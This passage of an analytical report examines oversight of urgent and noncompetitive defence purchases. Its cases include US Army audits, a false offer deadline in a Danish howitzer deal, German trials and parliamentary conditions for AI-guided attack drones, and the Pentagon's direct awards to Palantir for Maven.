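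Army officials were also late in writing performance assessments of their suppliers. Other contracting officers rely on these assessments to vet suppliers. If nobody has recorded that a supplier delivered a year late, it may seem reliable to the next buyer. Such gaps matter most in urgent purchases, because the buyers have the least time to learn about a supplier's record in other ways.

Services proved harder to check than goods. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Administration of Noncompetitive Contracts in Support of Ukraine* (2026) followed up on the 2024 audit by examining what happened after the awards. Briseño's *DOD Watchdog Finds Army's Ukraine Contracts Oversight Lax* (2026) reported that the auditors found the Army had too few staff to oversee $4.5 billion in noncompetitive service contracts and had not ensured that suppliers met all the requirements.

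The difference from ammunition probably comes from the type of work. An inspector can examine shells at the factory or on arrival, but repair work and training need someone who knows what the contract requires to be there while the contractor works. The Army could waive competition with one decision, but it needed people to oversee the work for as long as the contract lasted, and it had not assigned enough of them.

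### The audit of the urgency exception

The Ukraine audits began with purchases for a war, so they provide little evidence of whether Army offices claim urgency when there is none. Government Executive's *Improper time-and-materials contracts prove costly* (2010) describes an earlier inspector general's report on Army contracts for work in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such contracts pay suppliers for their hours and materials, so suppliers have little incentive to finish early. Officials regularly ignored the rules that required competition and a justification for this type of contract, at a potential cost of almost $3.7 million.

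On 23 September 2025, DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army’s Use of Unusual and Compelling Urgency Authority* (2025) announced a review of whether officials at selected Army contracting centres had complied with federal and Pentagon rules when they cited urgency. The results became public on 30 November 2026, when *Army misused emergency contracts for billions in purchases, IG finds* (Seck, 2026) reported that the Army had used the urgency exception for billions of dollars of purchases over two years.

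The sum is large compared with the $4.0 billion for which all US agencies cited urgency in fiscal 2025, so the Army was probably among the heaviest users of the exception. But the sum counts everything bought under the exception, whether properly or not, so the improper part could be much smaller.

The kind of misuse the auditors found also matters. An office can cite urgency when no emergency exists, perhaps because it started planning too late, and the public then loses a competition without good reason. Or an office can face a real emergency but break the conditions, for example by letting the contract run too long or by not approaching other firms that could have done the work. The direct award may then have been right, and the fault lies in how officials carried it out.

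This finding of misuse and the 2024 audit, which found every award justified, can both be right because the audits differed in scope. The 13 Ukraine contracts responded to an invasion that officials could not have planned for, and Congress soon passed a law specifically to support such awards. The later audit covered the Army's use of the exception more generally, which can include needs that officials could have foreseen, as with many bridge contracts. An office's clean record in wartime is therefore poor evidence of how it uses the same exception for ordinary purchases.

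### A false deadline in Denmark

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a purchase is really urgent, because the buying office holds the facts. A Danish artillery purchase in 2023 is unusual because outsiders could eventually check one of those facts, a date.

In January 2023 Denmark promised Ukraine all 19 of its new French Caesar howitzers, which left its own army short of artillery. The defence ministry chose replacements from Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and asked parliament's finance committee to approve the purchase of howitzers and rocket launchers for about 1.7 billion kroner (roughly $250 million). The ministry told the committee that Elbit's offer would expire at the end of January, and the committee approved the purchase within days. That summer it became public that the offer had been valid until the end of June.

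Denmark did have to replace its guns, but the deadline was false. The committee lost about five months in which it could have asked other makers for prices and delivery dates, or asked the ministry harder questions. Five months would have been too short for a typical large Pentagon competition, but ample for a limited one among a few invited makers.

Because of the error, parliament agreed to a fast decision for an untrue reason, but that does not prove Denmark bought the wrong guns. Elbit might still have made the best offer if Denmark had waited, and every month without artillery weakened the country's army.

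The committee failed as a safeguard because it relied on the ministry's account of Elbit's offer. Members could have asked for the page showing the offer's expiry date and checked it in minutes, without military expertise. The ministry's most senior civil servant lost his post in August 2023, after the error came to light, but the contracts remained in place.

American written justifications could have the same weakness. An officer has to explain why the need is urgent and certify that the explanation is accurate, but the approving official may see only a summary. Approvers could ask for the document behind each deadline, such as a supplier's offer, a commander's dated request or the expiry date of the current contract. They should also ask who set the deadline, because a seller can extend an offer and often will to avoid losing the sale.

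### When the same offices buy software

The Army Contracting Command, the main subject of these audits, handles more than 165,000 contract actions a year and about 70% of the Army's contract spending. Its office at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland was one of the five in the 2024 audit. That office signed a contract with Palantir for software from Project Maven, the target-finding programme, in the same month the audit came out. AI purchases at such an office involve the same kinds of files, approvals and supervision as the Ukraine contracts.

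An older audit suggests that the Army's justifications may be weakest for software. Law360's *DOD IG Finds Problems In Some Army Sole-Source Contracts* describes four Army information technology contracts, worth more than $83 million, for which officials had not properly justified choosing a supplier without competition. Four contracts are too few to compare fairly with the 13 for Ukraine, and the auditors were not looking at an emergency. Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. Officials can easily confirm that a war is under way and count the factories that make a particular shell, but the claim that only one firm's software will do usually rests on technical judgements about compatibility and the cost of switching, which a contracting officer has to take largely on trust.

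The price findings from Ukraine have little bearing on AI, because shells and software have different costs. The staffing findings are more relevant, because an AI system needs monitoring after delivery, much as a repair contract needs supervision. The Army could not find enough people to supervise maintenance, so it will probably struggle to find data scientists to monitor AI systems.

The quality checks that worked for ammunition are the hardest to apply to AI. An inspector sampling a batch of shells has a settled specification that defines a defective round. Without comparable standard tests for AI, an Army office would have to write its own into the contract before the supplier starts work. An undefinitized contract makes that harder because some of its terms are settled later, when the Army may already be using the system.

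## AI-guided drones for Ukraine and Germany

The HX-2, made by the Munich company Helsing, is an attack drone that uses AI to find targets and steer towards them. Ukrainian soldiers have flown it against Russian forces at the German government's expense. Germany is also buying it for its own army, along with rival drones from Stark, a Berlin start-up, and Rheinmetall, an established arms maker. Ukraine has been trying the HX-2 in combat and sending complaints to Helsing at about the same time as Germany has been testing it on ranges. The German parliament releases the money for its army's purchases in stages.

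### What the AI should do

The HX-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that flies to an area, waits above it and then dives into a target, destroying itself. According to Defense News (2026), AI software in such weapons analyses sensor data and proposes targets to a human operator a safe distance away. If the operator approves one, the drone locks on and tries to ram it.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black described a similar sequence in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). His crew normally flies the HX-2 towards a target that reconnaissance pilots have found, but the drone can also find one by itself. Once he confirms the target, the drone continues without him. He said it still could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed, so it may propose a wreck.

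According to the Kyiv Post, Helsing's drones for Ukraine should have had three AI functions: midcourse guidance to steer the drone on its way, visual target acquisition to pick out possible targets, and terminal guidance to control the final approach. Without them, the buyer has an expensive drone that still depends on remote control. The functions matter most when the enemy jams the radio link. An ordinary drone is usually lost if its pilot can no longer control it, but one with working terminal guidance can finish the attack.

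### Testing at the front

Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 drones, an earlier model it had developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. In early 2025 it announced 6,000 more drones, this time HX-2s. Ukraine's army did not pay for the drones it used, so its units could leave any they disliked in storage without wasting their own budget.

Many HF-1s stayed in storage. The Kyiv Post, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported that about 40% were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. Helsing had delivered around 2,000, so that would be roughly 800 drones.

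According to the presentation, only 25% of the HX-2 drones launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, and both models lacked all the components needed for the three AI functions. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), summarising the same investigation in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, wrote instead that some of the AI components were missing. Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming had cut the links between drones and operators. Ukraine paused further orders, and Germany did not plan to pay for more until Ukraine showed interest.

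Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many HX-2s failed at launch. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and said several Ukrainian units wanted the drone. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leaders had not reviewed or approved the presentation. The presentation is still significant evidence, because the customer's staff prepared it and had little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. But the published accounts don't include the number of drones the regiment tried, and a quarter would be a much weaker finding if it tried eight than if it tried 80.

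The newspaper Die Welt, quoted by Tobias Pflüger of the German anti-militarist group IMI, reported a second set of figures. One Ukrainian unit told the paper that about 40% of its missions with Helsing drones ended in a hit or near hit. Almost a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or technical defects. Enemy fire and faulty target tracking together accounted for about 15%. Helsing employees later went to the front with the unit, but several more drones crashed straight after leaving the catapult.

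DW's reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a day the crew had picked for its good weather. The drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, so its motor failed to start at first. The unit's senior sergeant said this happened occasionally with this type. The drone then took off, but clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew aborted the mission. On its next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and filmed it from another drone.

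Black's account suggests that target acquisition was working in at least some HX-2s by then. Helsing may have added it after November, or the presentation may have overstated what was missing.

Front-line use can replace part of a formal test because soldiers report faults directly to the people who can fix them. Black's crew has a support chat with Helsing, whose staff also visit. The senior sergeant said that the HF-1 had performed poorly at first too, but that Helsing improved it after complaints and it had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. Crews also face real, constantly changing jamming that a test range can only imitate.

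The method is less independent than operational testing. Helsing said that its own employees were testing the HX-2 at the front together with Ukrainian soldiers, so the developer helps to judge its own product. The soldiers DW interviewed had found several shortcomings but did not want to make them public. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance, and it did not answer a question about the hit rate. Failed tests also put soldiers at risk. Ukrainian military contacts said in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* that people can die if a unit tries something new that works less well than what it already had.

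### Investigating what Ukraine paid

Ukrainian investigators have found prices easier to examine than performance. Their main drone cases are not mainly about AI, and the best-documented one apparently involves Mavics, small camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI.

That case goes back to 2023, when the government gave Ukraine's state communications service 30 billion hryvnias to buy drones. ForUA's *Дрони для ЗСУ купували дорожче на 90%* (2026) reported in August that investigators had raised their estimate of the loss from 90 million to 254 million hryvnias, or about $5.7 million at the 2026 exchange rate. They named five more suspects: two officials of the service, two company representatives and a woman who they say really controlled the companies. Radio Svoboda's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень* reported that the contracts covered more than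 5,000 drones and that the investigation was complete. No court had yet decided whether anyone was guilty.

The alleged loss is less than 1% of the 30 billion hryvnias, but this does not show that the other 99% was well spent, because investigators examined particular contracts rather than a random sample. The new suspicions came about three years after the purchases, too late to prevent the losses, though the investigation could still lead to punishment for overcharging and perhaps recover money.

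Ukraine created the two bodies behind the case, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office, partly because closer ties with the European Union required them. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s anti-corruption agencies team up with top volunteer* that in November 2026 they agreed to keep exchanging information on defence purchasing with a fund run by Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones. His fund has bought 299,365 drones and so knows what they cost, which could help investigators recognise an inflated price in much less than three years.

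The State Bureau of Investigation, a separate agency, was also checking in July 2026 whether someone had artificially inflated the cost of drones bought by the Defence Procurement Agency, according to Regionews.UA's *Оборудка на 7 мільярдів* (2026). The headline figure for the alleged scheme is 7 billion hryvnias, or about $157 million, which may be the value of the purchases and not the overcharge. Searches took place the same week at Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers. RBC-Ukraine's *Vyriy проти ДБР* (2026) presents the affair as a dispute between the company and the bureau that could damage the whole industry. The searches do not establish guilt, and a wrongful search could disrupt production that the army depends on.

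Investigators have the most to work with when they can see what a supplier paid. Serhiienko (2026), in *Європейські журналісти виявили непрозорі схеми постачання дронів для ЗСУ*, summarises a journalists' investigation of Reactive Drone, a company registered in Prague. Over two years it bought Chinese drones for about 36 million Czech crowns and sold them to Ukraine's army for 692 million. The article gives the margin as almost 95%, which understates how unusual the price was:

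margin = (692 − 36) ÷ 692 ≈ 95% of the selling price

mark-up = (692 − 36) ÷ 36 ≈ 18 times the purchase price

Any spending on modifications, transport or repairs would reduce the profit, though it would have to be enormous to explain most of the difference.

Prices are harder to compare when no two products are alike. In August 2026 Ukrainians argued on Facebook over whether Skyfall and Fire Point drones cost too much. LB.ua's *Як рахують вартість дрона* (2026) explained that comparing different classes of drone can mislead. A long-range attack drone needs more fuel, structure and navigation equipment than a small one that flies a few kilometres. The problem is greater for AI guidance, because the software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy. An investigator can look up the price of a Mavic, but needs test results to check the price of an AI weapon, because a fair price for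 terminal guidance depends on whether it works.

### Germany's trials and the companies' answers

Germany began by buying drones to test. In April 2025 the defence ministry confirmed that it had ordered a large number of loitering munitions from two manufacturers, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. A spokesperson said troops would try them over an extended period before the ministry decided on wider use. The ministry did not name the firms, but the German defence site hartpunkt identified them as Helsing and Stark. A trial order like this leaves the buyer free to drop the product, provided it sets the conditions for doing so before soldiers come to depend on it.

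That October, Stark's drone, the Virtus, missed both its targets in a German army evaluation and, days later, both targets in a British exercise in Kenya, according to the Jerusalem Post, summarising the Financial Times. One of the drones in Germany veered off course and crashed in a wood with its battery on fire. Helsing's HX-2 hit five targets in the German session and 17 in Kenya, but a hit rate cannot be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of attempts.

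Four misses are also less conclusive than they sound. If *p* is a drone's true chance of hitting, the chance of missing four times in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁴

A drone that hits 70% of the time would miss all four in fewer than 1% of such trials, so Virtus was almost certainly less accurate than that in October. But a drone that hits 30% of the time would miss all four in 24% of them. The trial was good evidence that Virtus was not ready, but it was too small to give a good estimate of how much the drone had to improve.

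Stark did not deny the misses. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times", it said in a statement, presenting this as its way of developing weapons. A spokesperson told the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi that the company had also flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya (*Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). Resilience Media reported that Stark launched only two of the four drones it brought. Both accounts could be true if the other missions did not involve strikes or used different equipment.

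Many people in the industry defended Stark, including competitors. A source in the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that a company with no failures is probably not innovating hard enough. People in the industry have an interest in this argument, since one firm's failure can scare investors away from the others. The argument is reasonable for a prototype but much weaker for a weapon that an army is about to issue to soldiers. Nicholas Nelson, an investor, told the same outlet that "fake it till you make it" can be quite dangerous in defence.

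The way Stark ran its trials is more worrying than the misses. Two people told the Financial Times that the company would not let soldiers fly its drones. A trial flown by the maker cannot show whether ordinary soldiers can use the weapon. Stark's record in Ukraine does not make up for this. Its spokesperson said that the version used there relies on a separate reconnaissance drone to find targets, while the company was adapting the German and British versions to different needs. Combat use in Ukraine is therefore little evidence of how well the German version finds targets on its own.

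The ministry tested the drones again in December 2025 at an army combat training centre. DroneXL (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, citing anonymous sources, that both Helsing and Stark performed better than Rheinmetall, which had no functioning demonstrator. The ministry then planned contracts for the two start-ups and postponed Rheinmetall's.

These comparative trials were only a partial safeguard. When the Financial Times reported the October failures, it described Stark as one of three provisional winners of a German competition, with about €300 million for each. The December tests delayed one of the three but eliminated none. Rheinmetall announced a successful demonstration in February 2026 and received its approval in April. "We want to treat everybody equally", said Andreas Schwarz, who leads on defence budgets for the Social Democrats, one of the governing parties. When every entrant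 wins, a competition puts little pressure on the weakest. The three winners also had little reason to challenge the award, although other drone makers might have had one.

The ministry's better reason for keeping three suppliers was that one or two might never reach mass production. Schwarz also said that having three would let lawmakers direct later money to the best drone. The real competition would then come after the first contracts, if the ministry keeps publishing, or at least reporting, comparable results.

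### The budget committee's conditions

The ministry needed approval from the Bundestag's budget committee and submitted papers requesting it in February 2026. Resilience Media reported that the first order from each start-up was worth €269 million, with options that could raise Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. The copies the Financial Times obtained had the number of drones blacked out.

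Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* later gave quantities for the first orders. Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) gives figures for Rheinmetall, but it is not fully clear whether the number of drones it lists is for the first order.

| Drone | First order | Reported quantity | Average cost | Ceiling the ministry proposed |
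|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing HX-2 | €270 million | 4,300 | €63,000 | €1.46 billion |
| Stark Virtus | €270 million | 2,200 | €123,000 | €2.86 billion |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 | Almost €300 million | About 2,500 | About €120,000 | Almost €2.4 billion |

The averages are not pure drone prices. Rheinmetall's order also includes ground stations and initial training, and the others may include similar extras.

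Resilience Media could not explain why Stark's ceiling was so much higher, but the prices in the first orders suggest a reason. At those average prices, €1.46 billion would buy about 23,300 HX-2s and €2.86 billion about 23,400 Virtus drones. The ministry probably planned for equal numbers of both. If so, it was prepared to pay nearly twice as much for each Virtus, which, according to STARK (2026), takes off vertically and has a range of more than 130 kilometres.

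On 25 February the committee approved the first orders but reduced the rest. Großwald reported that the committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required the ministry to return for approval before spending more. Defense News described the €1 billion as options on top of the first order. The total for the two start-ups therefore fell from €4.32 billion to €2 billion by Großwald's account, or about €2.5 billion by Defense News's. Lawmakers also demanded regular reports, and the contracts let the government cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests.

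The most useful condition was that Germany could buy series-produced drones only after they passed qualification, the army's formal proof that a weapon is safe and works. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), Hartpunkt reported this rule in November and said that firm orders so far covered only the munitions needed for qualification. The quantities in the table are therefore closer to plans than to firm orders. The suppliers would lose most of their expected revenue if a test failed, so they have an incentive to fix faults, which an ordinary delivery contract would not give them.

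In September Stark cited a framework worth €2.9 billion. Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) pointed out that this figure does not appear in the Bundestag's record. It is close to the ceiling in the ministry's February papers, so Stark was probably quoting the contract's maximum rather than what parliament has agreed to spend.

The committee also discussed who owned the suppliers, a part of vendor vetting that many urgent purchases skip. The American investor Peter Thiel holds shares in Stark, and Green lawmakers argued that the government could not explain how much influence he had. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, said that Thiel's stake was below 10% and gave him no insight into the company's operations. Stark confirmed this in writing. A written commitment is hard to check, but it gives the government something to enforce.

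Pflüger also objected that former insiders work for both start-ups. Johannes Arlt, once a deputy defence spokesman for the Social Democrats in parliament, became a senior vice president at Stark, and Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf had worked in the defence ministry. Neither career proves that the firms gained an unfair advantage. Pflüger's other complaint was that public debate was almost entirely about whether the drones worked. When Germany discussed arming drones in 2020 and 2021, ethical rules for their use had been central. The committee's reported conditions cover money, maturity and ownership, but not which targets the AI may propose.

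Parliamentary control also depends on what the ministry tells lawmakers. Shortly before the vote on Rheinmetall's contract, junge Welt, citing the magazine Der Spiegel, reported that committee members had not been told the contract's price or quantities. The committee approved it on 15 April. The Danish committee that approved an artillery purchase on the basis of a false deadline also depended on what it was told. Germany's arrangement is safer because a first approval commits less money. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* reports that such binding conditions have since become the committee's normal practice.

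### Live warheads and a faster procurement law

Both start-ups' drones had hit targets with live warheads by mid-November 2026. Virtus passed this stage at the end of August, according to hartpunkt, and the HX-2 passed in November. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which reproduces a German military press release, explains that the drones had to hit specified targets reliably and that the warhead had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. Much of the work took place at the armed forces' own weapons test centre in Meppen, so the customer ran the trials, which was an improvement on Stark's flights in Kenya.

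The press release gives no number of shots or hits. Suppose the army wanted 95% confidence that a drone hits at least 80% of the time, the level of effectiveness that Ukrainian soldiers described to Resilience Media for equipment they already trust. Even with no misses, it would need 14 shots:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

A drone with a hit rate just under 80% would have more than a 5% chance of hitting 13 times in a row. Germany may well have fired more than 14 drones, and analysts can also learn from flights without warheads, but outsiders can't judge how strong the result is.

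Overall qualification was still under way. To save time, the ministry has let development, testing and preparation for use overlap, and it brought future users into the trials early so that the makers could act on their comments. Defense News noted that this overlap usually makes a purchase riskier, especially with new technology. An army may train its crews on a design that later changes. The military planned first deliveries for training before the end of 2026 (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). Under the committee's rule, those drones would presumably come from the qualification batch. Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania should be the first large unit to receive the weapons, from 2027. Rheinmetall's drone will finish qualification later because the ministry bought it later.

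During the trials, the government was also trying to speed up purchasing. Its procurement acceleration bill, published by the Bundestag, is meant to make contract awards and the building of defence facilities faster than existing law allowed. It also gives more weight to security interests in awards and makes joint purchases with partner countries easier. The 2009 defence directive already allowed EU buyers to negotiate without a published notice in a crisis. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2025, Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, praised the bill as a step towards more flexible and innovative purchasing. He had an obvious interest in it, since his company was then waiting for its contract.

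The drone programme only modestly supports the idea that slow awards were the main obstacle. The ministry had ordered the drones for trials by April 2025 and signed the main contracts ten months later. Nine months after that, neither drone had completed qualification. A law that cut the award from ten months to five would have brought the contracts forward to September 2025, a month before Virtus missed all four of its targets. The ministry would then have chosen with less evidence, and signing earlier might not have produced a working drone any sooner.

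### How a hit rate hides the AI

There is much more public evidence about whether these drones fly and explode than about their AI. At Meppen, testers specified the targets the drones had to hit, so those tests do not show how well the software finds a target among trees, wrecks and civilian vehicles. The tests in Germany in October 2025 may have come closer to showing this. According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, as quoted by Pflüger, those flights carried no live munitions and were partly for evaluating the software. However, the reported results cover only hits and misses.

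A hit rate combines several steps, and the AI controls only some of them:

chance of a hit = chance of launching × chance of reaching the area × chance of finding the right target × chance of hitting it

Two invented drones show how much this can hide.

| Invented example | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 95% | 65% |
| Reaches the area | 90% | 70% |
| Finds the right target | 60% | 95% |
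| Hits it | 78% | 93% |
| Overall hit rate | 40% | 40% |

Die Welt reported a 40% hit rate for one Ukrainian unit, including near hits. That rate could come from drone A, a reliable aircraft with poor AI, or drone B, an unreliable aircraft with excellent AI. The unit's other numbers can't be used to tell which, because they combine target-tracking failures with drones that the Russians shot down. An army would want to repair drone B's launch system but might do better to reject drone A.

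Hit rates also don't measure how often the software proposes the wrong target, the error that matters most to anyone nearby. If it proposes a farmer's truck and the operator approves it, a direct hit counts as a success. To measure this error, testers would have to place harmless vehicles and silhouettes of people on the range and count how often the software proposes them. They should also record how often operators accept a wrong proposal and how long they take to decide. Rheinmetall says that a human remains involved in every decision. It also says that one operator can control several FV-014s at once while automated routines identify and rank the targets, which leaves the operator less time to question each proposal than when controlling a single drone.

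The drones need a separate trial under jamming, with the AI functions switched on for some flights and off for others. If they hit equally often both ways, the buyer has paid for software that adds nothing. After such a trial, Helsing could no longer answer criticism with its hit rate alone, and Ukraine could decide which functions were worth ordering. Helsing keeps adapting the HX-2 to new Russian jamming, so a drone that passed at Meppen in November may be running different software by the time it reaches Lithuania.

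## Direct awards to Palantir by the Pentagon, NATO and Britain

Germany is paying three companies for the same kind of attack drone, partly so it can direct later funding to the best one. The American and British defence ministries, by contrast, have come to rely on software from Palantir, the company behind the NHS data platform, and that reliance now gives them a reason to buy more of it without competition.

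Urgency does little to explain Palantir's direct awards. In its contract database, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica lists one urgency award to the company, a $4.5 million licence to try out Palantir's platform in May 2020, during the pandemic. The far larger awards for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's best-known military product, grew out of an experiment.

### From prototype to production

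The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search surveillance footage with AI for people and objects that tired analysts might miss. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many military systems on one map. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A user clicks on an object to record it as a detection, the software proposes ways to strike it, and officers choose one. Stanley said the system replaces eight or nine others that commanders would otherwise have to check every day.

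Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Project Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Stanley's office. GAO found that the program had begun testing products from several suppliers before making larger purchases. But the Maven Smart System, the platform commanders use, is Palantir's own product. It is therefore easier for the Pentagon to compare object-detection models than to replace the platform that displays their results.

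Palantir built the Smart System under an other transaction agreement for prototypes, a route that can lead to a production contract without a new competition. In May 2024 the Army's contracting office at Aberdeen awarded a five-year production contract with a ceiling of $480 million. According to HigherGov's database entry *W911QX24D0012*, officials asked for one bid and received one. The entry lists the contract as both "Not Competed" and "full & open".

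Officers had at least tried the product before the large purchase. Defense One's *Pentagon bets $480m on AI-fueled intel platform* (2024) reported that the prototype had been part of a series of Pentagon experiments in sharing information between commands. Officers can learn from such experiments whether they find a system useful, but they can compare it with a rival's system only if the rival takes part.

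| Date | Award | Ceiling | Route | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Main Maven contract | $480 million | Direct award after a prototype | Move from prototype to production |
| September 2024 | Maven licences for all the services | $99.8 million | Commercial solutions opening | Simpler access |
| May 2025 | Increase to the main contract | $795 million more | Change to the direct award | Expected demand |
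| July 2025 | Army enterprise agreement | $10 billion | Merger of 75 contracts | Faster delivery, lower fees |
| January 2026 | One-year Maven order | $3.2 million | Direct award | Only one company can supply it |

The September 2024 contract is the hardest to classify. It extended Maven to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). The Army bought the licences through a commercial solutions opening, a simplified procedure in which an agency describes a need and companies propose commercial products. The procedure is formally competitive, but Federal Compass' *W911QX24D0026* gives the contract's purpose as "Maven Smart System (MSS) production licenses", and a rival could hardly offer licences for Palantir's product. Federal Compass also lists 999 offers, which is probably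 a placeholder.

These openings are meant to bring new suppliers into the defence market. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026), Palantir received 40% of the unclassified money the Pentagon committed through them in fiscal 2025. But the sum was only $27 million, and most of it came from a single award, so the percentage could be very different in another year.

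In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the main contract's ceiling to $1.275 billion, citing expected demand. The increase was larger than the original contract, and no rival could bid for it. Spending does support the forecast. By September 2025, about 16 months into the contract, officials had committed roughly $293 million. At the same pace, the five-year total would be

$293 million ÷ 16 months × 60 months ≈ $1.1 billion

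and the contract would have reached its original ceiling in the summer of 2026. But a forecast of demand is a reason to buy more software, and does not explain why it should all come from one company. A buyer that expects its needs to more than double could also use the remaining time to try a second supplier.

### One agreement for 75 contracts

By then the Army was using Palantir's software for much more than Maven. In December 2024 it agreed a follow-on contract worth $400.7 million for Vantage, which analyses data on troop readiness, logistics and recruiting (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract*, 2024). On 31 July 2025 the Army announced an enterprise agreement, a single contract that replaced 15 main contracts and 60 related ones (U.S. Army, 2025). It can last ten years and be worth up to $10 billion.

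The Army said the agreement would speed up deliveries and remove middlemen's fees, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025). Both benefits are plausible, since seventy-five contracts mean many negotiations over similar software, and an army that buys in bulk can ask for a discount. The $10 billion is a ceiling, so offices do not have to spend it.

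The merger also removes 75 end dates at which an office would have had to decide whether to renew a contract, and some of those decisions might have led to a competition. An office can still hold one, but it now has to do so on its own initiative, when it could simply place another order with Palantir.

Four months before the agreement, the Army cancelled plans for a different $10 billion purchase, Modern Software Development. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) presents the timing as a sign of a deliberate change in strategy. The timing is weak evidence that Palantir took work from other companies, because the cancelled contract seems to have been for developing software, while the agreement is mostly for existing products.

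### Maven becomes permanent

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at POGO, called this status "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg also ordered officials to move all Smart System contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement.

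Permanent status can improve oversight, because Congress can see and question a separate budget line. Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clarify who was accountable for the system's performance. Earlier testing may have been adequate, but the Pentagon was still promising rigorous standards nearly two years after the production contract, when, according to Bloomberg (2026), US forces were already using Maven widely in operations against Iran.

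The same order changed who decides whether the system is secure. Feinberg moved responsibility for Maven's authority to operate from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which also has to deliver the transition on time. He allowed that office to change the timetable if any task would slow Maven's delivery to troops. An office with both duties has a reason to approve the system quickly. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the hurried transition had probably left security flaws.

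DefenseScoop asked the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, whether the change could disrupt their work. Northern Command and Transportation Command had no concerns. Most of the others declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon, which also declined, citing operational security. Some details of a targeting system must stay secret, but it is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing which office tests it and whether it passed.

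### The memo called "Funding Palantir"

On 4 August, Feinberg issued his next instruction, a one-page memo with Palantir's name in its title, according to Vincent (2026) in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller to provide as much as $243.9 million for the company's services until the end of March 2027. Together with the armed services, they also had to look for money to cover the period from April 2027 to December 2028. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, called the document a draft.

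If the Pentagon spends the full amount by the deadline, Palantir will receive about $1 million a day:

$243.9 million ÷ 239 days ≈ $1.02 million a day

In its first 16 months, the main Maven contract cost about $600,000 a day. Feinberg justified the new money by writing that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. He wrote that this had already led to improvements but gave no figures. He did not name the products the Pentagon would buy or the budget that would pay for them.

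The memo also left out which contract officials should use and the legal ground for skipping competition, as Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* pointed out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*, contrasted this with the normal order, in which a department writes down its need before picking a supplier. The omission is not necessarily unlawful, because a memo is not a contract and contracting officers would still have to find a legal route for the money. But they can hardly do open-minded market research when their superiors have already chosen the company.

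The Army's enterprise agreement is the most likely route for the $243.9 million to reach Palantir. Only Palantir can fill orders under it, so the money could arrive without new competition and with little chance of a bid protest.

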